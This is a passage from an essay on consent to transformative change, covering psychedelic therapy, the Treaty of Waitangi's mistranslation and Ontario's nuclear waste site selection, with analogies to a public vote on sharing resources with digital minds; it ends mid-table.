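Even a successful vote would authorise only an attempt. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, makes the same point about parenthood. People can choose to try for a child, but many who want one cannot have one, and others have one without wanting to. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, go further and argue that most transformations are unchosen and come through illness, war or poverty. Voters who approved one division of resources could end up living under another if the forecasts were wrong or those in charge did not carry out the plan.

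It would also be hard to find out afterwards whether the voters had chosen well. Researchers studying whether children make people better off can compare parents with people who have no children, and their results are still mixed. A transition that affected everyone would leave no one living under the old arrangement for comparison. If everyone then said they were glad, it would be very hard to tell whether their lives had improved or they had only come to want the lives they had.

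## Psychedelic therapy and consent to a changed outlook

Doctors who offer psychedelic therapy give real patients a choice something like the one the vampires offer. The drug causes an experience that most patients cannot imagine beforehand, and some of them come out of it caring about different things. Doctors need informed consent before they give the drug, and medical ethicists disagree about whether any patient can give that consent.

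### The treatment and the changes that follow it

A patient usually meets her therapists for preparatory sessions, takes psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms) while they sit with her, and talks the experience over with them afterwards. *Ethics and ego dissolution* (Smith and Sisti, 2021) says that patients commonly report losing the sense of being a separate self (ego dissolution), feeling at one with other people and with nature, and believing they have learned something they cannot put into words. Some think they have met God. Not everyone has such an experience, but those who did tended to improve more in trials with cancer patients and with people whose depression had resisted other treatment.

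The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has yet to approve a psychedelic. Two developers, Compass Pathways and Usona, are competing to be first (Parrish, 2026, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*). Compass completed its application for treatment-resistant depression on 9 November 2026 (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). The company reports that three trials, with more than 1,000 participants in total, all met their main goal (Compass Pathways, 2026). Both developers may wait longer than they had hoped, because the FDA has reportedly shelved its fast-track voucher programme (Psychiatric Times, 2026, *Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin*). By early 2024, Switzerland, Australia and Canada were already giving psychiatrists special permission to use psychedelic therapy outside research, under certain conditions (Villiger, 2024, *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*).

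The evidence that psychedelics change people is suggestive but uneven. In an influential double-blind study from 2006, Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave volunteers psilocybin. Up to two months later, observers from the volunteers' communities rated their behaviour as changed for the better, as Kious, Peterson and McGuire report in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?* The drug's obvious effects make blinding difficult, so expectations may explain part of the result. Villiger cites several later studies in which an average of 76 per cent of participants, asked 6 to 14 months after their last session, ranked the experience among the most meaningful of their lives. Smith and Sisti report that personality questionnaires also show lower neuroticism and higher extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The rises in extraversion and openness look larger than those that follow ordinary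 antidepressants, although that comparison draws on separate trials.

Fewer people report that their values changed. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) cites an early pooled analysis in which 18 per cent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent for the worse. If those numbers hold, a patient has about a one in four chance of a noticeable shift in her values. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25 and 7 per cent.

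The change can be large. Jacobs describes a psilocybin trial with smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried to quit about seven times. Those who quit often later considered quitting one of the least important results. In a depression trial, the changes included a lasting switch to a vegetarian diet, which recovery from depression alone would hardly explain.

### The argument that consent is impossible

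Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford, uses this evidence to argue that patients cannot give informed consent to psychedelic therapy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Informed consent in medicine has two jobs. It stops doctors from treating people without permission, and it helps patients choose treatments that fit their own values.
2. A patient can choose a treatment that fits her values only if she understands its material effects and can weigh them.
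3. A lasting change in her values, priorities or outlook is a material effect on any plausible test.
4. She cannot know what the drug experience is like until she has it, and she cannot weigh the later changes properly because they may alter the very values she would use to weigh them.
5. So she cannot judge whether the treatment fits her values, and her consent is not informed consent as doctors normally use the term.

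Jacobs distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty about the odds. A patient who is told that an operation might leave her infertile can at least judge how much she would mind.

He also singles out psychedelics from medicine's many unfamiliar experiences because they can change what patients care about when patients aren't seeking that change. Someone having a first dental implant learns what a new kind of pain is like, but it rarely changes what she cares about. Some treatments, such as fertility treatment, do change people deeply, but patients seek that change. A depressed patient would usually count psychedelic therapy a success if her depression lifted, whether or not she became a different sort of person.

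Jacobs thinks patients can still authorise the treatment, even though they cannot tell whether it is right for them. Someone might pay $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, on the promise of an unspecified surprise if it lands on one. That would be unwise, but the gambler would clearly have agreed to it. Medical consent has to meet a higher standard than agreement to a bet, but Jacobs believes that well-prepared patients can meet it.

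Jacobs therefore wants the therapy to continue, but he would call the patient's agreement something else, such as "reflective commitment". He points out that doctors already treat unconscious patients in emergencies without informed consent. The comparison is weak, because emergency treatment is acceptable largely because nobody can ask the patient and waiting could kill her, whereas a depressed patient is awake and can say no. But the two functions of consent that he distinguishes are useful for thinking about a public vote. A yes vote might give officials permission to divide resources with digital minds and still be poor evidence that the division suited the people who voted for it.

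### Telling patients more

Smith and Sisti think doctors can obtain informed consent to psilocybin therapy if they tell patients more than usual. A doctor prescribing an ordinary antidepressant can cover the common and the severe side effects in a few minutes, because those are what a reasonable patient wants to know about. For psilocybin, Smith and Sisti propose "enhanced consent", which adds three topics: changes in values and personality, rare psychiatric risks, and whether the therapist may touch the patient, for example by holding her hand.

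Smith and Sisti suggest wording for the doctor to use. The doctor tells the patient that she may become more spiritual whatever she believes now, that her family may see her as different, and that nobody can tell her exactly what the experience is like. The doctor then asks, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?" Smith and Sisti have in mind patients such as an atheist who accepts that other people meet God under the drug but assumes that he would never take such a meeting seriously. He would be making much the same mistake as the woman in Appelbaum's interview, who understood random assignment but did not apply it to herself.

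Frankness about the psychiatric risks is just as important. In a survey of 1,993 people about bad experiences with psilocybin, most of them recreational, 39 per cent called their worst trip one of the five most challenging experiences of their lives. Three respondents described what sounded like lasting psychosis, though the survey could not show that the drug caused it. Patients in trials have also relived traumas, and some have recovered "memories" of trauma that their therapists could not verify.

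Psilocybin makes people suggestible, and that may be part of how it works, so patients who are told this might benefit less. Smith and Sisti argue that doctors still must not withhold a material fact to protect a treatment's effect, and that researchers would learn something if the effect did shrink.

Smith and Sisti's answer to the worry that patients cannot fully imagine what they are consenting to is less convincing. They note that people validly consent to marriage, new jobs and moving house without being able to imagine them fully. Jacobs responds that a spouse is not a professional with a duty of care towards a vulnerable client. Villiger adds that people enter relationships gradually and can quit jobs, whereas a single dose can change someone permanently in one day. Elsewhere in their article, Smith and Sisti concede that a patient can try ordinary psychotherapy and stop, but may have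 no time to reconsider once a single dose has taken effect.

### Knowing what one wants to leave

Villiger accepts that psychedelic therapy is transformative and that no description will let a patient imagine ego dissolution. He takes no position on whether Jacobs's account of informed consent is right, but argues that many patients can meet even its demanding standard because they understand the life they want to leave behind.

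Villiger's argument starts from Paul's example of a saxophonist, blind from birth, who is considering surgery that would let him see. Blindness has shaped his music and his identity, and he likes his life, which sight might improve or ruin. A severely depressed patient, by contrast, dislikes her outlook and wants a different one. Villiger reasons, as McKinnon did about gender transition, that someone whose present state is bad enough can rationally choose to change it without knowing what the new state will be like.

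The patient's misery is not enough by itself, since the treatment could make her life worse. So Villiger says she also needs rough answers to four questions, and he finds those answers in the early trials. "Response" here means a marked improvement in symptoms, and "remission" means the symptoms have largely gone.

| Question | Early evidence |
|---|---|
| How likely is improvement? | 57% responded in a pooled analysis; single studies ranged from 45% to 100% |
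| How large is it? | 45% reached remission in the pooled analysis; single studies ranged from 20% to 58% |
| How likely is harm? | 0.9% of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins University and 0.9% of 110 at a Swiss laboratory had negative symptoms afterwards |
| How bad is it? | A review of 43 studies found no serious long-term harm directly attributable to the drug |

A patient who cannot imagine the change can rely on these figures, much as Paul accepts that people can refuse heroin based on the science. Former patients can also explain how their change of outlook helped them recover, which gives her some idea of what the change is for.

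Villiger cautions that the figures may not hold for other patients or in busier clinics, because the trials excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders and gave participants close support. He recommends relaxing the trial conditions gradually and stopping if the balance of risk becomes unfavourable. He also doubts that the argument covers most smokers. Smoking does not usually make their lives miserable, and the participants who later thought quitting was unimportant seem to have had little idea what the treatment would mean for them.

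The argument has two further weaknesses. First, a wish to stop being depressed is a reason to seek treatment, but not necessarily this treatment. Jacobs mentions a trial that compared psychedelic therapy directly with standard treatment and found no significant difference in their effects on depression. He also mentions a trial for treatment-resistant depression in which three participants showed suicidal behaviour, perhaps partly because a much-praised cure had not worked for them. Second, Villiger treats any recovery from mental illness as a personal transformation, so that a patient who wants to recover wants to be transformed. But the patient may want her old self back and have no wish to become religious.

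Even so, his account explains better than Jacobs's why many patients seem to know what they are doing. It also suggests that voters with the same ballot paper could face very different decisions. A voter who cannot afford medicine resembles the depressed patient, while one who is content with her life is closer to the saxophonist.

Villiger concedes in a footnote that participants in many of the studies that produced the evidence probably could not have reasoned as he recommends, because the evidence did not yet exist. The first people to vote on a settlement with digital minds would be in the same position.

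### Doubts about the whole problem

Kious, Peterson and McGuire think the debate has exaggerated the difficulty. They point out that whether psychedelics are transformative in Paul's sense is partly an empirical question, and that nobody has measured how often the experience has the features she describes or how it affects people's understanding of their choice. When people call a trip one of the most meaningful events of their lives, that does not show that it was impossible to anticipate or that it changed their core values.

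They also doubt that transformative experiences form a separate class. Nobody knows exactly what appendicitis is like without having had it, and a novel or a conversation with a stranger can lead to events that change what a person cares about. People find out only afterwards which experiences changed them. They conclude that if every experience might be transformative to some degree, the label does not identify a special problem for consent.

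But a difference of degree can still be important. Someone who has had one abdominal operation can make a fair guess about what another will be like. Villiger argues that ordinary life gives people few such clues about ego dissolution, and fewer than it gives them about parenthood. Nobody can be sure in advance which novel will change a reader, but a novel is much less likely to change someone than psilocybin is.

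Their other argument is stronger. It holds that patients can give informed consent even if the experience is transformative. Patients also cannot fully appreciate life after an amputation or with an electrode in the brain, and doctors rightly accept their consent to both. Nor does consent require that a person's values stay the same. A patient can use her current values to judge the prospect of having different ones, as people do when they enter addiction treatment to lose a desire. One of the three authors does not want to take a psychedelic because they like their present values and the drug might change them. That is an intelligible reason to refuse, and it does not depend on imagining the trip. If one person can have an informed reason to refuse, it is hard to see why another could not have an informed reason to accept.

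Kious and his co-authors illustrate their view of consent with a doctor who prescribes a new diabetes drug after telling her patient everything she knows about it. Neither the doctor nor the patient knows that a toxin has contaminated the supply, and the drug poisons him. They say that the patient's consent was still valid and informed, because the doctor did everything she reasonably could to help him choose well.

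The example shows that the doctor did not wrong her patient. It is less clear that he was informed, since nobody would say he had agreed to take poison. Much of their disagreement with Jacobs is that he asks whether the patient was able to make a choice that fits her values, while they ask whether the doctor treated her with respect. On their view, officials could obtain valid consent to a division of resources by disclosing everything they knew, even if that was very little. That would be a lenient standard for decisions that nobody understands well, and it would at least have to come with a duty to find out more before asking.

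### Surgery, disease and abortion

Other writers think the problem goes well beyond psychedelics. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023), by the philosopher Karl Egerton and Helen Capitelli-McMahon, who works in plastic surgery, describes five cases based on patients in plastic surgery departments. In one, surgeons remove a cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth and rebuild the area with tissue from the forearm. Beforehand, they explain in depth how this will affect eating and speaking, and the patient is satisfied with the explanation. Six months later the patient is miserable and struggles to say what is wrong, but agrees that the surgeons gave proper warning. In another, a patient who has lost a middle finger to a circular saw turns down an attempt to reattach it because they "can't be bothered" with months of rehabilitation. Three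 months later the patient is content with the decision.

Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon argue that doctors face a dilemma in such cases. If a doctor treats the decision as normal, she will try to work out how much information is enough, though no amount would let the patient weigh the options. If she treats it as transformative, the principle of informed consent gives her no guidance about what to say. They object to enhanced consent because it supplies more description, when the patient lacks a way to think about becoming a different person. They suggest looking instead at trust between doctor and patient, and at whether people can later take ownership of what they chose, but admit they have no worked-out solution.

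The two patients show that careful disclosure does not guarantee a choice the patient will be happy with, but not that disclosure was pointless. The cancer patient knew that the alternative was a painful illness and probably death, and could decide on that basis without any insight into life after surgery.

Hofmann (2023), in *Undermining autonomy and consent*, argues that serious illness can also change people's values and outlook so much that it undermines rational decision-making and informed consent, though only in a limited number of cases. If he is right, a patient cannot avoid the problem by declining treatment, because the illness may transform her anyway.

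Räsänen (2025), in *Unexpecting*, applies the idea to abortion. According to his critic Johnny Sakr, Räsänen argues that consent to abortion may be less stable than people assume, because a woman cannot fully grasp beforehand what it will come to mean to her. Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, replies that the same reasoning would call virtually every major life decision into question. Continuing a pregnancy is at least as unpredictable as ending one, yet nobody demands special consent procedures for giving birth. He adds that people have long justified waiting periods and "protective" counselling by claiming that abortion is especially grave. He also notes that the law does not require patients to predict who they will become.

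Sakr's objection is strong against anyone who would block a choice because it is transformative. Stopping someone from choosing leaves her with the other option, which may change her just as much. It would be equally odd to cancel a vote because the voters could not imagine the result, and then let someone else decide for them. But the objection does not show that people are well informed when they make these choices. People accept one another's marriages and pregnancies partly because nobody else has a better claim to decide, and that reason does not apply to a vote that also binds the people who voted against it.

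Sakr would rather give people better support than demand foresight they cannot have. He calls this approach "scaffolded consent", a term he borrows from recent work by Neil Levy and Dominic Wilkinson. It covers timely care, unbiased information, counselling that does not steer the patient, and protection from coercion.

### Safeguards and what they rely on

Clinicians who give psychedelics already use safeguards of this kind. Most of these safeguards work because the treatment changes one person while the rest of the world stays the same.

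Therapists use preparation sessions to build trust, describe the range of possible experiences and explain how to handle a frightening one. Smith and Sisti want doctors to count these sessions as part of the consent process, so that the patient has several chances to ask questions. A public body could also spend months preparing voters for an AI transition. But therapists can describe the range of experiences only because they have watched many people go through them, so the value of preparation depends on the change being repeatable.

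The same is true of descriptions by past patients. Kious and his co-authors want these to come from a wide variety of people, and want doctors to warn patients that the experience may be disappointing or even horrible. Villiger points out that testimony also helps during the session, because a patient who has heard of ego dissolution can recognise it when it happens, even though she could not have imagined it beforehand. But there is a danger that psychedelics amplify expectations, so that glowing reports partly produce the experiences they describe.

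During the session, the patient has trusted companions. Research protocols require therapists to work in pairs, so that each has a witness and someone to consult. The patient needs this protection because she is unusually suggestible and may temporarily be unable to make decisions. The protection depends on the therapists staying sober while the patient's mind is altered. If a whole society were changing at once, it would be much harder to find companions whose own judgment had not changed.

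Therapists and patients also agree limits in advance, especially about touch. Smith and Sisti consider what should happen if the patient changes her mind under the drug. If she agreed to touch beforehand and now refuses it, the therapists must not touch her, even if she may no longer be competent to decide. If she refused beforehand and now asks for it, they may hold her hand, but ideally only after the second therapist has considered whether that is appropriate. A public settlement could follow the same rule by making it easier for people to withdraw a permission than to extend one. This works only for actions that the people in charge can stop, such as touch, and not for those they cannot undo, such as giving the drug.

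When treatment involves several doses, Kious and his co-authors recommend asking for consent again before each one. This requires that the change come in stages and that the patient be free to stop between them. By the second dose she knows what the drug is like, but she may be deciding with values that the first dose gave her. Jacobs quotes a similar warning about psychoanalysis from Saks and Golshan, who compare it to a religious conversion, after which a person no longer wants to go back. A doctor could partly guard against the influence of these new values by writing down, before the first dose, which changes the patient would consider harmful, and reading her the list before the second. Voters could also draw up such a list before an AI transition, though it would be of little use if they couldn't stop the transition.

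## The Treaty of Waitangi and the translated terms

The Māori chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, accepting a British governor, heard the government's proposal through a missionary whom the British had chosen as interpreter. A patient who takes psilocybin, by contrast, usually hears about the risks from a therapist who speaks her language. At the time of the treaty, roughly 80,000 Māori and perhaps 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand. By 1858, Māori were a minority, and the census that year counted about 56,000 Māori and 59,000 settlers.

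The fullest account of the signing is in *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti*, a 2014 report by the Waitangi Tribunal, the commission that has investigated Māori claims against the Crown since 1975. Its evidence comes mostly from European witnesses, because nobody wrote down the debate in Māori.

### Four days in February

Britain instructed its envoy, the naval captain William Hobson, to seek sovereignty over New Zealand with the chiefs' "intelligent consent", a demanding standard. Hobson seems to have had no finished draft of the treaty. He dictated notes aboard his ship, fell ill, and sent them to James Busby, Britain's official representative in New Zealand, who added a guarantee of Māori land.

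At four in the afternoon on 4 February, Hobson gave the English text to Henry Williams, the senior Anglican missionary in the area, and asked for a Māori version by the next morning. Williams worked on it with his son Edward, who was 21 and had grown up speaking the local dialect. Busby checked the result and changed one word.

Williams had reasons to want the chiefs to sign. The Bishop of Australia had written in January urging him to use his influence to get them to surrender sovereignty. He had also bought a good deal of Māori land, and the new government would investigate his title to it.

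On 5 February, about 200 Māori and as many Europeans crowded into a tent on Busby's lawn. Hobson told the chiefs that the Queen could not restrain her subjects in New Zealand unless they gave her the power to do so. No record shows him explaining that British law would apply to Māori as well. Felton Mathew, an official who could follow only the English, understood that the chiefs would cede sovereignty while "retaining full power over their own people". Williams then read out the Māori text and told the chiefs that the missionaries fully approved of it.

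Many of the chiefs were suspicious. Te Kēmara objected to a governor who would be "up" while he was "down", then ran up to Williams and accused him of taking his land. When Hobson said that all land unjustly held would be returned, another chief, Moka, asked the missionary Charles Baker for his own land back. Baker answered, "Will it, indeed, return?" and Moka concluded that the promises were false.

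A settler called Johnson, who dealt in spirits, told Hobson that the chiefs were saying "a great deal about land and missionaries" that Williams did not translate. William Colenso, a missionary who spoke both languages, later wrote that Williams had skipped only repetition. After Johnson's complaint, Williams and Busby defended their land purchases in English, and apparently no one translated this for the chiefs.

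Tāmati Waka Nene, whose speech may have turned the debate, argued that it was too late to send the governor away because foreigners already covered the land and the chiefs had no power over them. His brother Patuone reportedly held his two index fingers side by side to show that each chief would be Hobson's equal, and there is no record that Hobson corrected him.

The chiefs discussed the treaty that night and consulted the missionaries. Hobson had not expected them to reconvene the next day. He agreed to take signatures but refused to allow discussion. As Hōne Heke came forward to sign first, Colenso asked Hobson whether he thought the chiefs understood what they were signing. Hobson replied that he had done all he could. Busby pointed out that Heke had said the chiefs must trust their missionaries' advice. Colenso answered that the missionaries should then explain the treaty "in all its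 bearings", so that signing would be the chiefs' "own very act and deed". He was asking for something close to what Faden and Beauchamp later called autonomous authorisation.

Colenso gave way, and the signing went ahead. The Waitangi Tribunal's summary of its findings, *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014), reports that 43 to 46 chiefs signed at Waitangi, six at Waimate and 64 at Mangungu. When some of the Mangungu signatories tried to withdraw, Hobson dismissed their objections and declared the Queen's sovereignty over the northern districts "beyond dispute". NZHistory's *All about the Treaty* reports that more than 500 chiefs had signed by the end of the year. Only 39 of them signed the English text, 32 at Waikato Heads and seven at Manukau, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Te Tiriti o Waitangi*.

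### Sovereignty, kāwanatanga and rangatiratanga

The two texts differ most on what the chiefs gave up and what they kept.

| | English text | Māori text, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs gave | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | *Kāwanatanga*: government, or governorship |
| What they kept | Undisturbed possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *Tino rangatiratanga*: full chiefly authority over their lands, villages and everything they valued |
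| Land sales | An exclusive right of "Preemption" for the Queen | Agreement to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices, if the owners were willing |
| What they received | Royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Protection and the same rights or customs as the people of England |

*Kāwanatanga* was a recent word formed from *kāwana*, a Māori rendering of "governor". The chiefs had dealt with the governors of New South Wales and knew the word from the New Testament, where Pontius Pilate is a *kāwana*. Waiohau Te Haara, a former bishop, told the Tribunal that *kāwana* or *kāwanatanga* appears in about 160 verses of the Māori Bible, usually for someone who answers to a higher ruler. The usual word for the higher ruler was *rangatira*, or chief. Williams had also used *rangatiratanga* to mean "independence" in the declaration that northern chiefs signed in 1835. A chief who listened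 carefully to the Māori text could reasonably conclude that he was accepting a governor and keeping the greater authority himself.

The text was hard to translate in one night. The linguist Bruce Biggs asked how anyone could convey in a word or phrase a concept that lawyers need whole books to define. Several scholars think Williams should have translated "sovereignty" as *mana*, the highest authority a chief could hold. The Waitangi Tribunal agreed that a plain explanation of sovereignty would have needed that word, but doubted that Williams could have translated the English accurately and still persuaded the chiefs to sign. Like Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician, he could expect that a frank explanation would not get him the answer he wanted. By April, Hobson was using *rangatiratanga* to mean British sovereignty, so the British were claiming to have acquired what they had promised the chiefs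 would keep.

The chiefs also misunderstood the rule on land sales. Hobson wanted the Crown to be the only buyer, but Williams later recalled telling the chiefs that the Queen would have the first offer and that they could sell to anyone if she declined. Days after the signing, a chief called Hara offered land to a settler. When told that this was no longer allowed, he asked, "What! do you think I won't do as I like with my own?" His reply showed that he did not know what he had signed, which is the kind of misunderstanding that researchers now look for when they give trial participants open-ended comprehension tests.

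The Crown bought nearly all of the South Island within about 25 years of the treaty. After the wars of the 1860s, the colonial government confiscated more than three million acres in the North Island, though it later returned some of it. From 1865, the Native Land Court converted communally held land into titles held by named individuals, which made the land much easier for settlers to buy. By 1910 Māori owned little more than a quarter of the North Island.

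### The finding of 2014 and its critics

The Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 did not cede sovereignty. They agreed that a governor could control British subjects and keep the peace, while they kept authority over their own people as his equals. Britain had drafted and explained the treaty, so Britain was responsible for making its intentions clear. The Tribunal wrote that the Crown did not acquire sovereignty "through an informed cession", but it did not say how the Crown had acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. The NZ Herald has noted that the finding reversed statements in some of the Tribunal's earlier reports.

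Lawyers for the Crown argued that the chiefs understood they were being offered a governor who would be above them, because Te Kēmara and others objected to this. The Tribunal replied that some chiefs probably raised the fear to draw out a denial, and signed because Hobson and the missionaries reassured them. That seems the better reading of Te Kēmara, who signed the next day, but the Crown's argument is stronger for chiefs who refused to sign. The historian Alan Ward thought the evening discussion with the missionaries was probably more detailed than the public one. He and Samuel Carpenter held that sovereignty meant roughly civil government, which would make *kāwanatanga* a fair translation.

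The historian Ned Fletcher disagrees with the usual account for another reason. After years of studying the people who wrote the English text, he concluded that they used "sovereignty" to mean authority over British settlers alone, according to the University of Auckland's *Ned Fletcher* (2023). E-Tangata reports that, in his view, both texts protected Māori self-government. If he is right, the chiefs and the drafters largely agreed, and later officials did the wrong by taking more than the chiefs had granted. Australian Book Review's *The English Text of the Treaty of Waitangi*, a review of his book, criticizes much writing on the Treaty for serving present-day purposes rather than trying to understand the past on its own terms.

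The argument reached Parliament in November 2024, when David Seymour's ACT party introduced the Treaty Principles Bill. It would have defined the Treaty's principles in law, subject to a national referendum. ACT argued that the accepted principles distorted the Treaty's original intent and gave people unequal rights. The bill passed its first reading by 68 votes to 54, but Parliament rejected it by 112 to 11 on 10 April 2025. If it had gone to a referendum, an electorate in which Māori are a minority would have decided what their ancestors' agreement meant. When people accept newcomers on agreed terms, the newcomers may later have enough votes to reinterpret those terms.

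### What would void a medical consent

Courts in common-law countries generally hold that a patient has not consented to an operation if the doctor misled her about what kind of operation it was. If the doctor described it correctly but left out a risk, her consent usually stands, though she can sue for negligence.

By this test, the mistranslation is the most serious defect. A chief who thought he was accepting a governor for the settlers had not agreed to let a foreign parliament make laws for his own people, just as a patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to surgery. But the patient has still agreed to the examination, and the Tribunal similarly held that the chiefs had made a real agreement, though a narrower one than Britain claimed. If voters misunderstood a division of resources, someone could work out which parts they had understood and treat only those as authorised.

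The chiefs' inability to foresee what would happen would not by itself void their consent. No one in 1840 could have described the Native Land Court to them, and patients validly consent to treatments whose long-term effects nobody knows. But Hobson could have told the chiefs some of what they did not know. He knew that Britain meant to make law for everyone and to be the only buyer of land, and a reasonable chief would have wanted to hear both. A doctor who left out comparable information would be at fault for failing to disclose it.

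An interpreter's stake in the outcome removes most of the reason to believe that the person consenting understood, though it does not void the consent. Suppose a surgeon's business partner, who profits from the operation, interprets for a patient who speaks no English. She can give valid consent if he translates accurately, but if he slants the explanation, neither she nor the surgeon will notice.

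The chiefs knew that Williams had a stake, because Te Kēmara had shouted about it in front of everyone. They had reason to be wary of him, but they could not tell from this which words were wrong. Williams could also have misled them without being dishonest. The Tribunal allowed that he may have chosen *kāwanatanga* in good faith, though it thought he must have known that *tino rangatiratanga* promised more than the English text did.

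Some chiefs had another adviser, the French Catholic bishop Jean Baptiste Pompallier. He claimed to be neutral, but Te Kēmara told Hobson that the bishop had warned him that signing would make him a slave. Pompallier also feared for his mission under British rule. Even so, the historian Claudia Orange judged that the chiefs he advised had grasped the Treaty's effect more accurately than most. An adviser with an opposing interest can be useful even if he isn't impartial, because he has a reason to point out what the other adviser plays down.

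Neither adviser was a fully independent check. A fairly simple one would have been for a second translator, who had not seen the English text, to translate the Māori back into English before anyone signed. Hobson could then have read for himself that the chiefs were offering him a governorship.

### What repair could restore

New Zealand has gone further than most countries in trying to repair a defective agreement. Since 1995 the Crown has completed around 80 settlements with Māori groups, worth roughly NZ$2.7 billion, according to News Wire's *NZ Treaty of Waitangi Settlements Explorer*. Some settlements give Māori groups a share in the control of rivers and mountains, and the Whanganui River and Mount Taranaki are now legal persons. The Tribunal has also officially considered how the chiefs themselves understood the Treaty, which was possible partly because a Māori text survived. The spoken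 promises, which the Tribunal counts as part of the agreement, are much harder to recover. A government that relied on advisers to explain a settlement to voters would be wise to keep a record of everything the advisers said.

The settlements have returned only part of what Māori lost, and some Māori groups call the sums fundamentally inadequate. Ngāpuhi, the northern people whose chiefs were among the first to sign, still have no final settlement. Money and land also cannot restore the position the chiefs held in 1840, when Māori far outnumbered the settlers and the chiefs could have insisted on other terms. Māori now have to negotiate any new agreement with a state that already governs them.

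The repair also depends on the continued goodwill of that state. The Tribunal's recommendations are generally not binding, as Te Ao Māori News (2025) noted of the Tribunal's latest report on the north, which called for laws requiring local councils to form partnerships with Māori. *NZ First Targets Waitangi Tribunal in Major Election Policy* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that, before the 2026 election, the New Zealand First party proposed winding back the Tribunal itself. People who rely on a right to reopen an agreement need some assurance that the stronger party cannot abolish that right.

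### Differences from an AI transition

Neither the Tribunal nor these historians make the comparison with AI, and it has limits. Northern Māori had dealt with Europeans for decades. Makoare Taonui, who spoke against Hobson at Mangungu, had been to Sydney and cited the treatment of Aboriginal people there as a reason to want no governor over Māori. He had seen some of what British rule could do to an existing population, whereas nobody has seen a society in which digital minds outnumber people.

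The chiefs also had interests, rivalries and advisers that Hobson did not control. Voters could have a range of advisers too, but if they all relied on similar AI systems to explain the proposal, each system might make the same mistake. Voters would be better placed in other ways, because they could take years to decide and insist on helping to write the terms, whereas the chiefs first heard the text on 5 February and began signing it the next day.

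Finally, the newcomers to New Zealand were human. The chiefs could guess that settlers wanted land, trade and safety, because they wanted these things themselves, and both sides knew what it meant to count people. A digital mind might be able to copy itself a thousand times in an afternoon. If voters had agreed to "an equal share for each person", the copies could claim nearly everything, even though the agreement was written in the voters' own language.

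## A nuclear waste site in Ontario and the use of independent advice

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) spent 14 years looking for a community willing to live near the country's spent nuclear fuel, and offered interested communities money to hire their own advisers. The chiefs at Waitangi, by contrast, had about a day to consider the treaty, and an interpreter whom the British had chosen. In November 2024 the NWMO chose a site in northwestern Ontario, near the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, after both had voted yes. Most of the voters could not have checked the geology themselves, and the fuel will stay dangerous for longer than any government has lasted.

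### What a host cannot know

Used fuel leaves Canadian reactors in bundles about half a metre long. Medicine Hat News (2024) reported that about 3.2 million bundles were already in storage and that current reactors would eventually produce about 5.5 million in total. NWMO plans to seal the bundles in corrosion-resistant containers, surround the containers with clay and bury them in rock about 500 metres down. NWMO's *Moving Forward Together* (2010), the plan for the site search, describes used fuel as a potential health risk for "many hundreds of thousands of years".

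The timetable in the Township of Ignace's *Hosting Agreement Summary* (2024) covers less than a thousandth of the time the fuel is hazardous. Workers would place fuel underground from 2043 to 2104, and monitoring would end in 2174. NWMO leaves it to "future society" to decide how to close the repository and how long to monitor it afterwards.

The rock has to contain the fuel through future ice ages, when people may have forgotten what is buried there. Even the rock's present condition is partly uncertain. NWMO argues that very old groundwater at the site supports its safety case, presumably because water that has stayed in place for so long suggests that little moves through the rock. But NWMO had taken only limited samples, according to NetNewsLedger's *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review* (2026).

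Residents mainly lack knowledge of the probabilities. People in a town that has lived off mining can picture shafts and trucks, and they can understand what a leak would mean without knowing how likely one is.

### Nine steps and a way out

NWMO invited communities to volunteer in 2010 and promised to choose only one that was "informed and willing". Its plan had nine steps.

| Step | What happens | Can the community leave? |
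|---|---|---|
| 1 | NWMO publicises the search | It has not yet joined |
| 2 | A community asks to learn more, and NWMO screens it in two to three months | Yes |
| 3 | NWMO studies existing data on the area for one to two years | Yes |
| 4 | NWMO drills boreholes and studies the site for about five years, and neighbours join the discussion | Yes |
| 5 | The community decides whether it is willing, and on what terms | Yes |
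| 6 | NWMO picks a site and the two sides sign a final agreement | Until it signs |
| 7 | Federal regulators review the project | No, but regulators can refuse |
| 8 | NWMO builds an underground facility to confirm what the rock is like | No, but regulators can refuse an operating licence |
| 9 | NWMO builds and runs the repository | No |

From the second step, a community could ask NWMO for money to hire independent experts to advise on the project or on NWMO's results. The money came from the companies that own the waste. NWMO also promised to set up review groups and to agree on their members and terms of reference with the communities. In South Bruce, a farming municipality near Lake Huron that also volunteered, the money paid for staff, studies and peer reviews. Sarnia News Today's *Updated funding agreement signed by South Bruce and NWMO* (2022) notes that, under the agreement, accepting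 the money did not count as consent to the repository.

Drilling a borehole, unlike taking a first dose of psilocybin, is unlikely to change what people want. Residents could learn a great deal about the site while they were still free to refuse it.

The weak point is that the community loses its right to withdraw before NWMO builds the underground facility needed for final confirmation of what the rock is like. After losing that right, residents depend on regulators to stop the project if the rock turns out to be unsuitable.

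### The votes of 2024

Ignace was the first of 22 communities to come forward. By 2020 NWMO had narrowed the search to two areas, and in each one a municipality and a First Nation both had to agree.

Ignace's council signed a hosting agreement with NWMO on 18 March 2024, before residents had voted. The Township of Ignace (2024) insisted that signing neither settled nor influenced the decision on whether the township was willing to host the site. A good argument for signing first is that people can judge an offer better when they have seen its terms. In April, anyone aged 16 or over who lived or owned property in the township could vote. South Bruce held a referendum in October. The sums below are in Canadian dollars.

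| | Ignace | South Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | About 62% | 69% |
| Yes | 495 | 1,604 |
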